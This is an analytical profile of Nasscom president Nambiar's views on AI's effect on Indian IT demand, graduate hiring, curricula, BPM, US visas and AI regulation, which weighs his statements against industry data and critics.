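As president, Nambiar has mainly argued that AI will create more work for India's technology companies than it takes away. Much of what he says about jobs, degrees and visas follows from that. Nasscom's own statements on regulation are far more specific than anything he has said himself.

### The case for more demand

Nambiar wrote in a New Indian Express article of 12 October 2026 that AI "will not shrink the demand for software; it will multiply it". He argues that before a company can use AI, someone has to put the company's data in order, connect the AI to older systems, secure it and adapt it to the industry. He therefore expects every business to need more software and more people to build it.

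He had already defended this view when investors doubted it. In an Economic Times interview, apparently from early 2026, which Visit in Rajasthan reposted as *‘Concerns wrong’*, he called it "strongly wrong" to think that tools such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork would eliminate technology services. He argued that large companies need help with their complicated systems and regulatory duties. On 24 February, shares in TCS, Infosys and other firms fell by 4 to 7 percent, a day after Anthropic announced that Claude could streamline COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Nasscom officials replied that updating such code was a $1.6 trillion opportunity, according to *IT industry likely to hire 135,000 employees in FY26, projects Nasscom* (Kelkar, 2026).

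Investors and Nasscom can agree that AI makes this work cheaper and still disagree about the effect on revenue. If the price of a project halves, IT firms earn more only if clients order more than twice as many. Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset* describes clients who want more output for the same money or less, which would hold revenue down even while demand for software rises.

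Nasscom published its main figures on 26 June 2026. It estimated that the industry was earning $10–12 billion from AI services and that nearly a quarter of technology services companies had moved AI projects from pilots into production, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution* (2026). About 85 percent had platforms for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nasscom also forecast that agentic AI could open up another $300–400 billion of spending across the global industry by 2030. Nambiar himself was more modest that day, saying that Indian firms had guided clients through several changes of technology and were well placed to do it again.

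All these figures come from the industry's own lobby. Das (2026), in *Tech services to remain relevant in AI era*, attributes the case to Nasscom's US CEO Forum, a group of executives who sell these services. Its chair, Ravi Kumar S, was Nambiar's last chief executive at Cognizant. The $10–12 billion is only 3 to 4 percent of the industry's revenue, and some of it may be work that clients would have bought anyway under another name. Nambiar has been fairly open about this. In February he told reporters that AI made up 5 to 6 percent of revenue "in the best case" and that not every company reported it.

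Growth in total revenue hasn't sped up yet. Nasscom expected revenue to grow 6.1 percent to $315 billion in the financial year ending March 2026 (FY26). The industry would need to grow 10 to 12 percent a year after that to reach Nasscom's old target of $500 billion by 2030. In July, Sangeetha G (2026) reported in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* that the ratings agency Crisil expected growth to stay muted that year and the next.

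On 24 November, Nasscom asked the government to include a three-year "AI Services Transformation and Innovation Scheme" in its next budget. It argued that AI was changing what clients want, how firms do the work and how they charge for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). The request suggests that Nasscom is less sure of a smooth transition than its forecasts imply, although an industry can expect more demand and still want help with the transition.

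### Fewer openings for graduates

Nambiar sounds more cautious about people starting their careers. Nikkei Asia reported on 6 November 2026 that he had warned that new graduates would have a harder time as AI takes over basic coding and software testing. According to a summary the next day, IT之家's *印度IT行业领袖警告* (2026), he thought this could last until India's software exporters had adapted.

In April he had sounded more reassuring, telling Padmanabhan (2026), in *AI is now the 'foundational operating system'*, that the industry, with about six million workers, "continues to be a net employment generator". He said new jobs would come from startups, AI companies, GCCs and traditional IT services, and gave examples such as AI ethics leads and people who test AI for safety in hospitals or banks. He described IT services teams in which AI carries out clearly defined tasks and people check the results.

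The two statements are compatible because the April one is about the total number of jobs and the November one is about who gets hired. FY26 shows how these can change separately. Bizz Buzz's *AI era reshapes India tech, but growth endures* (2026) gives Nasscom's totals, Visit in Rajasthan's *Top five IT firms shed nearly 7k jobs in FY26* (2026) gives the combined figure for the largest firms, and The Mainstream's *AI to boost India’s tech growth and hiring outlook despite short-term slowdown* covers TCS's hiring plans.

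| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Industry revenue, FY26 | up 6.1 percent |
| Industry staff, FY26 | up 2.3 percent, or 135,000 people |
| Staff at the five largest IT firms, FY26 | down by nearly 7,000 |
| New graduates hired by TCS | 44,000 in FY26, about 25,000 planned for FY27 |

In February, Nambiar called the gap between revenue growth and job growth a "non-linearity" and said he was pleased that the industry was still adding staff. Much of the increase came from GCCs, which employed about 2.36 million people that year. Nasscom officials acknowledged that campus hiring had fallen significantly. In August, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) likewise reported that demand for technology work was growing 10 percent a year while entry-level IT roles eased.

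So demand can grow while graduate openings fall. But the weaker link between revenue and headcount also weakens Nambiar's reassurance about total jobs. On Nasscom's figures, revenue per employee rose by about 3.7 percent in FY26. At that rate, the industry adds jobs only when revenue grows faster than 3.7 percent, and the threshold rises if AI increases output per person more quickly. Crisil expected both net hiring and revenue growth to stay muted.

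In October 2025, NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), which the government think tank wrote with Nasscom and the consulting firm BCG, estimated that India's technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or create up to 4 million. Nambiar's public position is closer to the upper end. Vineet Nayyar, a former chief executive of the IT firm HCL Technologies, was more sceptical. In February 2026, he said Indian IT companies would put profits before employment and that large startups would have to create the jobs, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

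Others expect junior work to change rather than vanish. Rajesh Varrier, Nambiar's successor at Cognizant India, took this view of "freshers", or new graduates, in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) reported on a white paper from IIT Madras, an engineering university, which also argued that AI could take over routine tasks and change what junior employees do even where their jobs survive.

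Experts in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) warned that cutting graduate hiring could leave India short of experienced workers later. Each firm saves money by leaving the training to its rivals, but if they all do this, they will have no experienced workers to hire in ten years. A trade association is well placed to deal with this problem. In a February interview with Investment Reports (2026), Nambiar named "responsible AI-led workforce planning" as a Nasscom priority, but he didn't say how many graduates its members should hire.

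### What universities should teach

Nambiar told Investment Reports that new staff often need months of further training because of a significant gap between what graduates learn and what companies need. He wants universities to close this gap. On 9 July 2026, in Thiruvananthapuram, he said Nasscom was working closely with the University Grants Commission, which regulates Indian universities, to put AI into curricula "across levels". He also argued that healthcare, manufacturing and government should adopt AI, according to Prokerala's *NASSCOM bats for AI-driven transformation of education system* (2026).

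Nasscom has also worked on engineering education. News On AIR's *Govt collaborates with industry for overhaul of AI curriculum* (2026) reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met an AI Curriculum Taskforce on 28 May. Nambiar attended, according to Daily Excelsior's *AI curriculum taskforce suggest learning from industry, practical exposure for Er students*. The task force and Nasscom had studied computer science degrees and found that AI coverage had expanded but teaching methods, infrastructure and practical experience were lacking. Daily Excelsior also listed Nambiar as a director of the Cognizant Foundation, so he seems to have kept a tie to his former employer's charity.

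Companies would gain from these changes because universities would take over part of the training that companies now pay for. The benefit to students is less certain, because better courses help them compete for jobs but don't bring TCS's hiring back up to 44,000 graduates.

Teaching engineering skill and judgment may be harder than teaching students to use AI. A Nasscom report of 14 July rated nearly 70 percent of early-career technology workers as proficient with AI but only about 23 percent as "AI-native", its term for a higher standard that also includes engineering skill and judgment. Nasscom's strategy chief, Sangeeta Gupta, warned that India could end up with a workforce that merely relies on AI, according to Prokerala's *India well-positioned to become global hub for AI-native talent* (2026).

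### Business process management

Nambiar was less optimistic about BPM as Nasscom's chairperson in 2023–24, when DT Next reported his view that outsourcing staff faced the greatest risk of replacement by AI. He also said then that people were overestimating generative AI in the short term and underestimating it over five to ten years.

In a speech on 30 September 2026, reported by Rediff, he argued that AI was reinventing India's BPM industry, not making it obsolete as many had feared. The industry earns nearly $60 billion a year. He wanted BPM firms to become the "orchestration layer" for their clients, coordinating AI agents, company software, data and human judgment to complete a whole process. An insurer, for example, might pay one firm to settle claims from start to finish, with AI handling the simple ones and staff the disputed ones. His priorities were to redesign processes around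 AI, combine human and AI work, and change how the world sees Indian BPM, which many people still associate with call centres.

Nambiar's argument here is about what BPM firms can sell, not how many people they will employ, and a firm can sell more with fewer staff. A BPM company that settles claims with AI agents and half its former staff would count as reinvented by his description, but the workers who left would be in the position he had warned about as chairperson.

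### Visas

Nambiar wrote his October article after the US government suspended certain technology companies from applying for permanent labour certification, known as PERM. An employer usually needs this certification before it can sponsor a foreign worker for a green card (permanent residence). He was not very worried, because Indian IT companies accounted for fewer than 1,400 of the previous year's 117,849 certifications, or about 1.2 percent.

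He argues more broadly that the debate confuses immigration with skilled mobility. Immigration concerns who settles in a country, while mobility covers the temporary postings to client sites that global delivery relies on. He thinks policies that treat the two as the same hurt the companies they are meant to protect, and that AI makes mobility more important because the necessary skills are scarce in many places.

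He also argued that Indian firms rely less on visas than before. The leading firms received 10,162 H-1Bs, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, in 2024, down from 14,792 in 2015. H-1B workers made up a low single-digit percentage of staff at the top ten companies. The fall in numbers is stronger evidence than that percentage, which counts the hundreds of thousands of employees who work in India. H-1B workers' share of the firms' American staff would be higher.

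The PERM figure has a similar weakness. Firms that rotate people through client sites never needed many green cards, so suspending PERM would affect them less than the tighter H-1B rules he mentions later in the article. American law also doesn't separate the two categories as neatly as he does. A worker on an H-1B can seek a green card, usually starting with PERM. His main evidence for the benefits of mobility is a Cato Institute estimate that skilled immigrants account for about 40 percent of American productivity growth, but many of those immigrants settled.

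Critics of the H-1B object to the temporary arrangement that Nambiar defends. In *H-1B Visas and Prevailing Wage Levels* (2020), Daniel Costa and Ron Hira found that 60 percent of certified H-1B jobs had wage levels below the local median for the occupation. They think workers whose right to stay depends on their employer can't easily ask for more. They wrote the paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to American unions, six years before Nambiar's article, and it covers all employers, not only Indian ones. Nambiar answers part of the complaint by pointing to more local hiring and to the more than $1.1 billion that Indian companies have spent on American science and technology education, but he gives no figures on wages, which were Costa and Hira's concern.

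### Regulation and responsible AI

Nambiar made his fullest statement on AI's risks at a Nasscom conference on responsible AI in January 2026. Padmanabhan (2026), in *AI is now a foundation of governance and growth*, reported his warning that AI without responsibility also "scales harm". He said that bias becomes harder to see, errors spread through whole systems, and nobody knows who is accountable. He mentioned deepfakes and automated systems that make life-changing decisions with little recourse for the people affected. He disagreed with those who say regulation will kill innovation, saying "it will enable it even better".

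His predecessor, Debjani Ghosh, had taken a different line in February 2024, when she said the best way to distract the government was "to get them focused on regulation", according to CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024). But Nambiar did not name a rule he wanted to make compulsory or say what he would leave voluntary. His position is no clearer in an earlier interview, MIT Sloan Management Review India's *The Inflection Point for Indian Tech*, apparently from 2025. Asked about regulatory challenges, he mostly advised companies on how to adopt AI, and elsewhere he called for fewer regulatory bottlenecks in fields such as biotech and aerospace.

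Nasscom itself has been specific. On 5 November 2025, the government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), whose seven principles include "Innovation over Restraint". Two days later Nasscom welcomed them, as Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025) reported. Its position was:

- **Existing law:** the government should rely on current statutes and amend them where it finds real gaps, before it considers a general AI law. Regulators for each sector should lead on enforcement.
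- **Voluntary:** companies should reduce risks mainly through voluntary measures, and a system for reporting AI incidents should not punish those who report.
- **Liability:** legal responsibility should be graded, not the same for everyone.

The guidelines said India did not yet need a separate AI law, which Nasscom called a "near-verbatim reflection" of its own position. Nambiar's January remark probably fits this position. He leads the organisation and proposed nothing new, so he most likely meant enforcement by existing regulators.

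His own examples make the voluntary part harder to defend. Someone who is denied a loan by an unexplained automated decision needs a right to challenge it, which a company's pledge doesn't provide. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* argues that the guidelines "bet on self-regulation" and could undermine the safeguards they promise. Nasscom can answer that banking or consumer law may already cover such a case. Whether those laws are enough depends on how well the sector regulators do their job.

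The government may not stay with this approach. On 11 June 2026, Vaishnaw said India needed a new AI-specific law because the existing IT Act dates from 2000, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. She noted that the government might instead add AI provisions to a planned revision of that act.

Nambiar has made no known statement on severe AI risks, such as losing control of advanced systems or AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons. He came closest in his January speech, when he said companies were deploying systems that learn, decide and persuade on a scale that human judgment can't cope with. He then turned to bias, deepfakes and accountability. Nasscom's November statement praised the guidelines for avoiding rules on "hypothetical harms", a term that could cover any disaster that hasn't happened yet. India's central bank has been less willing to wait.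 In early June 2026 it gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from the most advanced AI models.
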